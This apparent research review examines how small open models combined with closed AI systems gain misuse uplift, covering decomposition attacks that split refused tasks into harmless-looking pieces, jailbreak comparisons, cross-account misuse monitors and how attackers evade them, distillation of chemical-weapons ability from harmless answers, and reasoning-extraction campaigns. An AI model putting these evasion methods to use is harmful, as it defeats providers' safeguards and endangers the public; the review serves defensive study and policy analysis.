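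A model's marginal contribution depends on which models are already available. Someone with Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus can already reach 49.7%, so releasing Llama 2 70B would not raise the best score, even though that model has the largest combined uplift in the table. Meta actually released Llama 2 first, which means Mistral 7B was the release that raised the best score, from 42.7% to 49.7%. The two pairs may also succeed on different cases, and then a user who tried both would do better than either figure.

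Without any Claude 3 model, the best score in the experiment was Mixtral's 25.3%. Adding Claude 3 Opus, which scored 0% alone, nearly doubled it. Other closed systems might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't include them.

### Images, and tasks without an obvious split

Jones and colleagues ran three more experiments. In one, the closed image generator DALL-E 3 made ordinary pictures of adults, and a small open model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, edited them into explicit ones. Across three sets of 100 descriptions, the pair succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, compared with 4%, 2% and 12% for the better of the two models alone. The researchers graded these pictures themselves instead of relying on GPT-4, and they didn't know which method had produced each one.

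The other two experiments covered tasks that a person can't easily divide. The open model proposed three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the closed system solved them, and the open model used the solutions as worked examples. On 130 hacking tasks, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 10.8% to 21.5%. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 2.3% to 5.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

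The last experiment shows why the single-model control matters. Mistral 7B had to write posts that would turn a simulated reader against a politician. It succeeded 47.3% of the time in one request and 71.7% with help from Claude 3 Opus, an apparent gain of 24 points. But Mistral 7B reached 68.0% when it worked through the same steps alone, so Claude accounted for less than 4 points of the gain. When the posts had to persuade two readers at once, Claude added about 8 points.

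These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, tasks written mostly by language models, and GPT-4 as the judge for everything except the pictures. A lenient judge would raise every score, so it wouldn't by itself explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that later closed models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks at all. If the closed model will do the whole task, a user has no reason to divide it.

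### Questions that closed systems refuse

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues set out to build a benchmark that required dividing the task. Existing tests were unsuitable because weak models already did well on some of them and closed systems readily answered others. For example, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in one leading misuse dataset.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write thousands of new multiple-choice questions and put them through three filters. Three capable models that rarely refuse had to agree on the answer. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question. Two weaker open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the questions passed all three filters, leaving 50 biology questions and a smaller cybersecurity set.

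In the main test, Qwen2.5 7B split each biology question into smaller, harmless-looking ones, a closed system answered those, and Qwen chose the final answer. The researchers first trained Qwen on harmless questions to make it better at splitting them. They also tried four jailbreak methods on each closed system.

| Closed system | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided with Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
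| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Dividing the questions worked far better than jailbreaking on GPT-5, the system that resisted jailbreaks best. On most of the other systems, both worked about equally well. If providers keep improving their defenses against jailbreaks, dividing tasks will become relatively more attractive.

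The combined uplift is smaller than the table may suggest. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because refusals counted as wrong answers, but a user could get about 25% by guessing. Qwen2.5 7B scored between 28% and 33% when it did every step itself, and adding GPT-5 raised that score by roughly 17 to 23 points. The gain may be smaller for refused questions in general, because the test set included only questions that the weaker models usually got wrong.

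Closed systems still refused some of the smaller questions. GPT-5 answered 48% of them, compared with 1% of the original questions, but refusal training still blocked about half of what the user needed.

In a control, splitting up questions that a closed system would answer directly lowered accuracy. This supports the idea that the closed system's knowledge drove the gain. The uplift was smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because closed systems refused fewer of them.

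A user with enough hardware could have done better by running a larger open model alone than by pairing a small one with a closed system. Qwen2.5 7B scored 50.6% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen2.5 72B scored 68% without it. The 7B model gained the most from GPT-5. The 72B model gained 10 points, and Qwen3 235B, which scored 73% alone, gained nothing.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measure uplift over the open model alone, which can exaggerate the benefit of combining two models. They report that Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.5 together scored 81%, 47 points more than Llama alone. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.7% when asked directly. If both tests used the same version of Gemini, the pair beat Gemini alone by only 16 points.

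All of these results come from multiple-choice questions whose answer key is based on agreement between models. Picking the right option out of four is much easier than writing correct instructions, so we can't infer from the scores how far a real project would get.

### Tests from 2026

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence about a model close to small. The open model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its refusals removed. At 35 billion parameters, it is slightly over the cutoff for a small model, but an enthusiast could run it on a workstation at lower precision.

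Sun and colleagues started with 491 synthetic programming tasks that two commercial models refused outright. The local model divided each task into two to six pieces, sent each piece to a closed service once, and assembled the answers. The researchers then ran automatic tests on the programs. This is clearly better than using a language model as the judge, because code that looks plausible but doesn't work fails the tests.

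The pair completed 262 of the 491 tasks, or 53%. The local model had failed all 262 in a direct attempt, but that attempt gave it each task whole. It might have completed some of them alone if it had divided them and solved the pieces itself. The single-model control that Jones and colleagues used would have shown whether it could.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which work through a task in many steps, rather than single answers. The open model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is weak by current standards but not small. Given a hard cybersecurity exercise, it delegated narrow jobs to copies of the closed GPT-5.2, none of which saw the overall goal. On ten exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 37% to 40% with the copies' help.

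GLM-5, a stronger open model, solved 90% of the same exercises alone and between 90% and 100% with GPT-5.2's help. As with the larger Qwen models, combining the two gave less uplift because the open model needed little help.

In a simpler version with a single conversation, GPT-5.2 solved 44% of twelve exercises directly, and the pair solved 64% when gpt-oss-120b chose each request based on the last answer. The 20-point gain is interesting because GPT-5.2 was already willing to do the work. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues call these exercises an "uplift subset", and they don't report how well GPT-5.2 does when it plans the steps itself. Planning all the steps in advance did worse than passing along the whole exercise (28% against 42%).

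### Defenses that track users

If each request looks harmless, a provider has to look for a pattern across many. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tested how well a filter works on single requests. They measured the chance that it would rate a random piece of a refused question as more suspicious than a random piece of a permitted one. Random guessing would score 50%. A standard filter scored 60%, and 76% after training on this kind of attack. After the same training, it scored 89% on jailbreaks.

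Their next defense kept the 30 most suspicious requests from each user's history and had a language model read them together. Keeping the most suspicious requests, rather than the most recent, stops an attacker from burying the harmful ones under hundreds of ordinary questions. With a 70-billion-parameter model reading the requests, the chance of ranking an attacker above an ordinary user rose from 71% to 86%.

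That sounds good, but false alarms were still very common. When the researchers set the defense to catch 90% of attackers, between 81% and 87% of the users it flagged were innocent. (The paper labels these figures false-positive rates, but each is exactly one minus the precision, the share of flags that were correct.)

This problem is worse because attackers are rare. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that a provider can block or review only a small fraction of ordinary traffic, so a monitor should be judged by how many attacks it catches at a given false-positive rate. If 100 of a service's million users are attackers, a monitor that catches 90% of them and flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users.

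An attacker can also spread the pieces over several accounts. To detect this, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests from all users and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. They hid attacks in simulated traffic with 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one. The monitor caught 66% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.5% of ordinary conversations. At the same refusal rate, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55%. With only 10 ordinary conversations per harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of ordinary conversations. Harmful conversations are presumably much rarer on a real service than in these tests, so the monitor's advantage there may be smaller. The researchers say it helps but "does not solve" the problem.

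Sun and colleagues explain why the problem of divided tasks may be impossible to solve with request records alone. A provider can see what customers ask and which account they use, but not who combines the answers afterwards. Suppose a harmful task needs four pieces, and for each piece there is also one ordinary customer who makes the same request. Blocking any one piece would stop the task, but the provider can't tell the attacker's request from the customer's, so it has to block both, thereby blocking one in four ordinary requests.

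For attackers who try each piece once, the lowest success rate that a provider can guarantee is

lowest success rate = 1 − B / D

Here B is the average number of ordinary requests the provider is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. One test had 91 tasks, made up of 365 pieces, and one ordinary request matching each piece. D was 91, so stopping every attack meant blocking 91 of the 365 ordinary requests, or 25%. A provider willing to block only 1% of them, between three and four requests, would still let attacks succeed 96% of the time.

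A provider can stop attacks much more easily when it recognizes its customers. If ordinary requests come from familiar accounts and the attacker's come from new ones, blocking new accounts can stop every attack while also blocking only 0.8% of the matching ordinary requests. But this protection weakens when attackers can try again. With the provider's losses held to 1%, attacks succeed 37% of the time after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

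Practical defenses did worse than these theoretical limits. Sun and colleagues tested eight defenses, allowing each to block at most 1% of matching ordinary requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defense that met both conditions let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt when the kind of task was new to it.

One of the eight was an adaptation of the monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, and it stopped nothing. The results probably differ because of the ordinary traffic used in each test. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web conversations, so an attack could be detected by its unusual subject matter. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, ordinary customers asked for the same pieces as the attackers. Which test is more realistic depends on the task. Many people need a program that sorts files, but few need help with a rare laboratory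 technique, so tracking should work better against tasks with unusual pieces.

Providers can also do more than inspect requests. Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts more reliably, limiting retries, and making it hard to create new identities. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks. These measures would make tracking more effective, but ordinary customers would lose some privacy and convenience.

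### Observed misuse

Attackers divide tasks in practice. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a group used Claude Code against thirty targets, with separate software splitting the operation into small jobs that looked innocent. Anthropic uncovered the operation by connecting evidence from different sessions. A person can also combine the answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues report that before an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the perpetrator asked ChatGPT separate factual questions rather than how to build a bomb.

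Neither case is known to have involved an open model. Some attackers do use both kinds. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), citing a WIRED story, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found four groups using Claude and open-weight DeepSeek models between May and August 2026. This doesn't show that they divided tasks between the models, since a group might simply switch when one refuses or costs too much. These groups often got past the safeguards by claiming that their work was authorized security testing, which is an ordinary jailbreak.

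Few publicly documented cases of real misuse involve a closed system doing the harmless part and an open model the harmful part, and none of these cases establishes it for a small model. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a provider sees only the harmless requests and the rest of the work takes place on the user's own machine. CrowdStrike could see which models the groups used because the groups had left their servers open to the public. Biasini (2026) had similar access for the security company Cisco Talos in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, which uses prompt logs collected on attackers' machines that ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini.

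Providers' own reports also measure uplift differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. That comparison can show that Claude helped, but measuring what an open model added would require estimating what the same attacker could have done with Claude alone.

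## Distillation: training an open model on a closed model's answers

In distillation, someone saves answers from a closed system (the teacher), fine-tunes an open model (the student) on them, and then uses the open model alone. They need the closed system only while they collect training data, whereas someone who divides tasks between the two models needs it for every new task.

Most distillation is routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that leading labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Researchers use it too, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives the example of prominent early work on reasoning that built on Google's Gemini. The worry is that a student model might learn enough from a closed system's permitted answers to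 do things the closed system would refuse to do.

### How a student learns from text

During fine-tuning, the student goes through each of the teacher's answers one token at a time and predicts what comes next. The training then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ_t ln p(token_t | the question and all earlier tokens)

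Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of 10%, the token adds 2.3 to the loss, and at 60% it adds only 0.5. Lowering the total over thousands of answers makes the student write more like the teacher.

A company that distills its own model can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token as well as on its text. Outsiders get only the text, so their student learns less from each token. Text is still enough for distillation, so a provider can't prevent it by withdrawing log-probabilities.

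Training on harmless answers could improve a model at a forbidden task. For example, a model trained on thousands of careful answers about baking bread will probably get better at pastry too, partly because the two share facts about flour, fat and ovens. It may also pick up useful habits, such as giving exact quantities and putting the steps in a workable order. The model probably learned plenty about pastry during pretraining but gave vague answers, and the bread training helps it use that knowledge, which researchers call elicitation.

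Now suppose the teacher's provider uses filters to block requests and answers about pastry. Bread recipes would get through, so the provider would also have to refuse questions about bread to stop the student from learning.

### The chemical-weapons experiment

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this with chemical weapons, a subject that Anthropic's filters target. They collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to a few thousand harmless chemistry questions, after screening out anything that might directly help someone make a weapon. They then fine-tuned four open models on the answers, using versions that other people had already altered to never refuse. Two of the four, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, are small enough for a workstation. The others were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

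The test consisted of eight chemical-weapons tasks that Anthropic researchers had earlier used to evaluate the company's filters. Kaunismaa and colleagues calculated how much of the gap each student recovered, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its safeguards as the ceiling. The average recovery over the eight tasks ranged from 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's scores for uninteresting reasons, so the researchers ran two controls with roughly the same amount of text. In one, each open model trained on answers it had written itself. In the other, it trained on school and undergraduate chemistry textbooks. Both controls produced small gains or made the models worse. The closed system's answers therefore contributed something that neither extra training nor basic public material did. (The textbooks are a rather low bar for public material, since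 a determined person could also use research papers.)

Longer answers were another possible explanation, because the grader tends to reward detail. Kaunismaa and colleagues kept the answers to similar lengths in all but one of their experiments. They also checked whether the students were only copying Claude's style, by training Llama 3.3 70B on Claude's answers about several other subjects. These answers were similar in length and format, so style alone would have helped about equally in every subject. But the gap recovered fell from 33.7% for the subject closest to the test to 7.4% for one of the others.

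The remaining experiments mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, and their results depended heavily on the teacher and the data:

| Teacher | Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, first set | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, second set | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Harmless | 71.1% |

The second and third rows show that a user limited by safeguards to harmless answers recovered about a third less of the gap than one who could also get harmful answers. But a better teacher model more than offset this protection, since training on harmless answers from Claude Opus 4 worked better than training on harmful answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

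The 71.1% figure still uses the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its ceiling. The share of the gap recovered rose with each new release from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though the open model stayed the same. More data also helped, although some tasks stopped improving early.

Stricter filters gave no measurable protection against distillation in one test. The test used an Anthropic demonstration system whose filters had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks with few serious failures. The system refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions, including very basic ones. But it still answered other harmless questions, and training on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers from a similar Claude model without the filters.

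### How far to trust the scores

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 8 against a reference answer, with 4 meaning the two were equally good. To check these scores, Kaunismaa and colleagues had experts on chemical weapons compare 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. Gemini chose the same answer as the experts 88% of the time.

That is fairly good agreement, but the pairs came from models of very different ability, so some were probably easy to judge. The grader may be less reliable when two answers are close. The other four tasks had no expert check.

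A more serious weakness is that the grader caught only about half of the planted mistakes, and in chemistry one wrong step can ruin everything after it. The improvement would still be real if the grader missed mistakes equally often before and after training. But a student model that has learned to write like Claude may also make mistakes that are harder to spot, and then its score would rise by more than its usefulness.

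The closed model's own answers also scored well below verified procedures on harmless chemistry tasks. To check the grader, Kaunismaa and colleagues had it score published procedures for these tasks that experts had already verified. The procedures averaged 4.6, compared with 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 0.8 for Llama 3.3 70B's. If the forbidden tasks followed the same pattern, recovering 38.8% of the gap between the two models would raise Llama's score from 0.8 to 1.5, still far below that of a procedure known to work.

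The experiment shows that training an open model on harmless answers can make it write better instructions for forbidden tasks, as judged by a reasonable but imperfect grader. It doesn't show whether anyone following those instructions would succeed. Nobody tried any of the answers in a laboratory, and a written procedure leaves out much of what a person needs to carry it out, such as materials, equipment and practical skill.

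### What the smallest model gained

The 24.7% result for Llama 3.1 8B is some of the most direct evidence that a small open model can gain forbidden abilities from a closed system. Claude refuses these tasks, so the improvement over the original Llama model is also the uplift from combining the two models.

The percentage is easy to misread, however. The 8B model presumably started lower than the 70B one, which would make its gap larger, and a smaller share of a larger gap can be just as big an improvement. Here is an example with made-up starting scores:

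| | Before | Ceiling | Gap recovered | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model | 2.0 | 4.0 | 38.8% | 2.78 |
| 8B model | 1.0 | 4.0 | 24.7% | 1.74 |

Both models gain about three-quarters of a point. But the trained 8B model still does worse than the 70B model did before training, so training it helps only people who can't run the larger model, such as someone with just a laptop.

The experiments with stronger teachers concentrated on the 70B model, so the 71.1% figure shouldn't be applied to small models. A stronger teacher would probably help small models too, but they can store fewer facts and may learn less from a very good answer.

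Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and current small models are much better. They would need less help to reach the old ceiling, but the best closed systems now also give much better answers to learn from. These changes have opposing effects on the gap recovered, so a new experiment would be needed to show what a model such as Qwen3.8 27B could gain from a current teacher.

### Copying by AI companies

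Kaunismaa and colleagues' students learned from a few thousand answers. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of collecting vastly more, usually to make a model better at everything rather than at one forbidden task. These are the main campaigns that the two companies have described:

| Published | Accuser | Linked to | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges |
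| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28 million responses |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 151 million exchanges |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Moonshot, in part | 16,000 prompts at one point in July |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and produced over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The labs collected Claude's answers for their own models to imitate, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

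The June figure comes from Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), and the larger September figure comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The two figures may overlap. The September operation targeted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Some of the seven labs also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, which a provider can't easily stop by watching for suspicious accounts.

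The campaign against OpenAI was much smaller and also targeted hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the models into revealing reasoning that users aren't supposed to see, without breaking into the company's systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that 4,000 users sent the 16,000 matching prompts OpenAI observed on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI shut the campaign down, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

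OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its story includes no reply. Anthropic gave somewhat more detail about its February attributions, which it based on internet addresses, request data and shared infrastructure. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check any of these records.

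### How much of the progress comes from copying

The US government takes the strongest position. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling closed models, which they call the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knows about it. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out what the copied data would have cost to produce.

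CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distill, and that those gains could matter more as AI systems begin to speed up AI research. MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped in its own training.

Copying may not explain so much. The number of exchanges measures a company's effort, not how much its model improved. Interconnects treats the size of that improvement as the central question. The obvious test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data, but only the accused companies could do this with their own models.

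Some of the reported numbers are also small. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the February exchanges, although Anthropic could count only exchanges with Claude. The agencies' advisory refers to billions of tokens taken across all the American companies, while developers train leading models on trillions.

That comparison isn't decisive, since a small amount of carefully chosen data can have a large effect late in training. Kaunismaa and colleagues' student models improved noticeably after training on about 10 million tokens. But those models were learning a narrow skill, and making a model better at everything presumably takes much more data. The companies went to great trouble to get the data, so they evidently thought it was worth having.

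The advisory also contains inconsistent details. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, even though that model is open-weight. These mistakes are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, but they don't disprove its main accusation.

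Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in these accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses the February campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China. It says the Chinese labs' apparently rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and so doesn't show that export controls have failed. The evidence supports the claim that several companies copied on a large scale, but it's unclear how much worse their models would be without the copying.

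### From large students to small ones

The best-known student models in these campaigns are far too large to run on a workstation. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The agencies also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is in the same line as the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. So most of the large-scale copying doesn't directly involve small models.

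The gains can still reach small models in a second step. DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models on R1's answers, including the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions used in the proxy-tuning experiments. If R1 learned from American models, as the agencies claim, those smaller models indirectly did too. NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Alibaba of using distillation to improve its Qwen family, which includes both large and small models, but don't specify which sizes benefited.

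Anyone with enough hardware can take the second step, not just the original developer. They can run a large open-weight model, collect its answers and train a small model on them. Because they run the large model themselves, no provider can refuse a question or close their account, and they can collect harmful answers as well as harmless ones.

Each round of distillation probably loses some of the teacher's capability. Suppose a closed system scores 80 on some task, a large open model 40 and a small one 20, and that each round closes half of the gap. Training on the closed system's answers raises the large model to 60, and training on the large model's answers then raises the small one to 40. If the large model had stayed at 40, the small one would have reached only 30. So 10 of the small model's 20-point gain came from the closed system, even though the small model's owner never used that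 system.

This makes the uplift easy to overlook. Once the improved small model is public, any later study of combined uplift will use the model's score of 40 as the baseline, so the result won't include the closed system's earlier contribution.

Distillation may copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic argues in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. Its example is Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, which it accuses of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. If true, this would be the most worrying case, because Zhipu's GLM models rarely refuse offensive-cyber tasks. But Zhipu also has capable researchers, and the accusation doesn't establish how much of the models' cyber ability came from distillation.

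### Defenses and what they cost

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its new defenses had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%, though it called the evidence early. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the more precise claim that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The figure therefore measures how much of Claude's hidden reasoning they obtained, not how many ordinary answers they collected.

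Reasoning is especially useful to a student model because it shows how the teacher arrived at an answer. Anthropic tested this by training students on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one that saw only summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tests, and students trained on the full reasoning generally did better, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战*, 2026).

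These results are a good argument for hiding the reasoning, but 71.8% is still a high score. We can't tell how much the student learned from the summaries without knowing what it scored before training. Hiding the reasoning removed most of the benefit if the student started at 70%, but if it started at 40%, the summaries were nearly as useful as the full reasoning.

According to 许, Anthropic defends itself by limiting who can reuse or edit conversations that contain reasoning, running filters that detect attempts to extract the reasoning, and making repeated attempts more expensive. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

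*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filters now check for reasoning hidden in the instructions a model sends to other programs. In OpenAI's own test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Six AI models carried out the attacks, so the test doesn't show how well the defense would work against a determined group of people. OpenAI also bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others.

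Anthropic's measures against distillation also burden ordinary customers. Some developers had to update their software to work with its limits on editing conversations. Anthropic reports that its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since September 24, it has also charged for blocked requests, so customers may pay for legitimate requests that were wrongly blocked. Anthropic has given up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens.

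Hiding the reasoning also reduces safety. O'Shei argues that customers need it to follow what an autonomous agent is doing. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and customers who can't see it may notice the problem only after the agent has done damage.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more aggressive defense, in which providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. That is arguably worse than a refusal, because a customer who is refused knows to look elsewhere.

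### Stopping a small set of harmless questions

The new defenses protect a model's hidden reasoning, but the method that Kaunismaa and colleagues demonstrated can work without it. Their first teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no separate stage of hidden reasoning, and the students learned from its ordinary answers. Hiding the reasoning of newer models would make them less useful as teachers, but their finished answers are better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A plain chemistry question is not an attempt to extract reasoning, so a filter that looks for such attempts is unlikely to block it.

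Scale also matters. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February involved thousands of times more exchanges than the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues. If a provider blocked 99% of an operation as large as the one Anthropic linked to Alibaba, which involved 151 million exchanges, about 1.5 million would still get through. That is hundreds of times more than the experiment used, although losing the other 99% would be a serious setback for a company trying to improve a general-purpose model.

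A provider could instead look for patterns in the requests. Anthropic lists heavy traffic on a few subjects and highly repetitive requests among the signs of distillation. Thousands of similar questions from one account might stand out, but a company that makes study materials could send much the same requests. The total traffic would also be small for a large service. The campaign that OpenAI stopped averaged only four prompts per user at its peak on July 24 and 25. OpenAI could recognize those prompts because they were written to extract hidden reasoning, and harmless questions wouldn't have that feature.

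Banning an account is also less effective against distillation than against most other misuse. Someone dividing a task loses access to the closed system once banned, but someone who has saved a few thousand answers can still train on them. To prevent this, a provider would have to act before it had much evidence, for instance by verifying customers' identities before answering detailed scientific questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues' results suggest that the restriction could be fairly narrow, since answers on less closely related subjects helped much less. But the strict filters they tested refused nearly all of the direct chemistry questions and still let through enough related answers to train on.

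## The argument that small models are low risk

Someone who thinks developers should release small models freely can defend that view with an argument that has four premises:

1. A small model alone gives no serious help with grave harm.
2. Developers should judge a release by what the model can do alone.
3. Whatever the model adds in combination with a closed system, people can already get from small models in circulation.
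4. Closed providers can block the ways of combining the two from their side.

Together, these premises would imply that small releases need only light checks. But the argument needs only the premise that a small model is harmless alone and any one of the other three: combined uplift doesn't count, it isn't new, or providers can prevent it. A critic therefore has to show that small models are dangerous alone or rebut all three of the other premises.

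Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is the best-known supporter of fewer restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that he published an essay alongside the model, asking the US government to reduce regulatory obstacles to open models. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks that others discuss. His argument applies to open models of every size, so it doesn't depend on small ones being harmless.

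### What small models can do alone

Meta applied the first premise when it assessed its own model, Muse Glimmer. Meta's download page for the model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Meta inferred the same rating for cyberattacks and loss of control because Glimmer is broadly weaker than the closed Muse Spark 1.0, which already had that rating. This inference is reasonable if Glimmer is also weaker at the dangerous tasks, not just on average.

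On a virology test, Glimmer scored 37.0%, Qwen3.6 27B 33.7% and Gemma 4 31B 43.5%. Kimi K3, a far larger open model, scored 48.0%. Gemma, the best of the small models, came fairly close to that, though it is unclear how useful a model that scores 48% would be to someone planning harm.

Small models have also improved quickly without getting bigger. The open models below all have roughly 30 billion parameters. Their scores are from GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The last score comes from Meta and the others from Epoch AI.

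| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | January 2025 | 62% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | August 2026 | 83.5% |

OpenAI's closed model o3 scored 83% in April 2025, so Glimmer reached the same level 16 months later. The real lag may be longer, because public tests can overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models of all sizes on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

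Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to put a rate on this kind of progress. They fitted a trend to open models' scores on five benchmarks and found that the size needed for a given level of performance halved about every 3.3 months:

parameters needed after t months = parameters needed now / 2^(t / 3.3)

Under the formula, a task that takes 70 billion parameters today will take 5.6 billion in a year and about 36 million in three years. The three-year figure is hard to believe, so the trend probably can't be extended that far. Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

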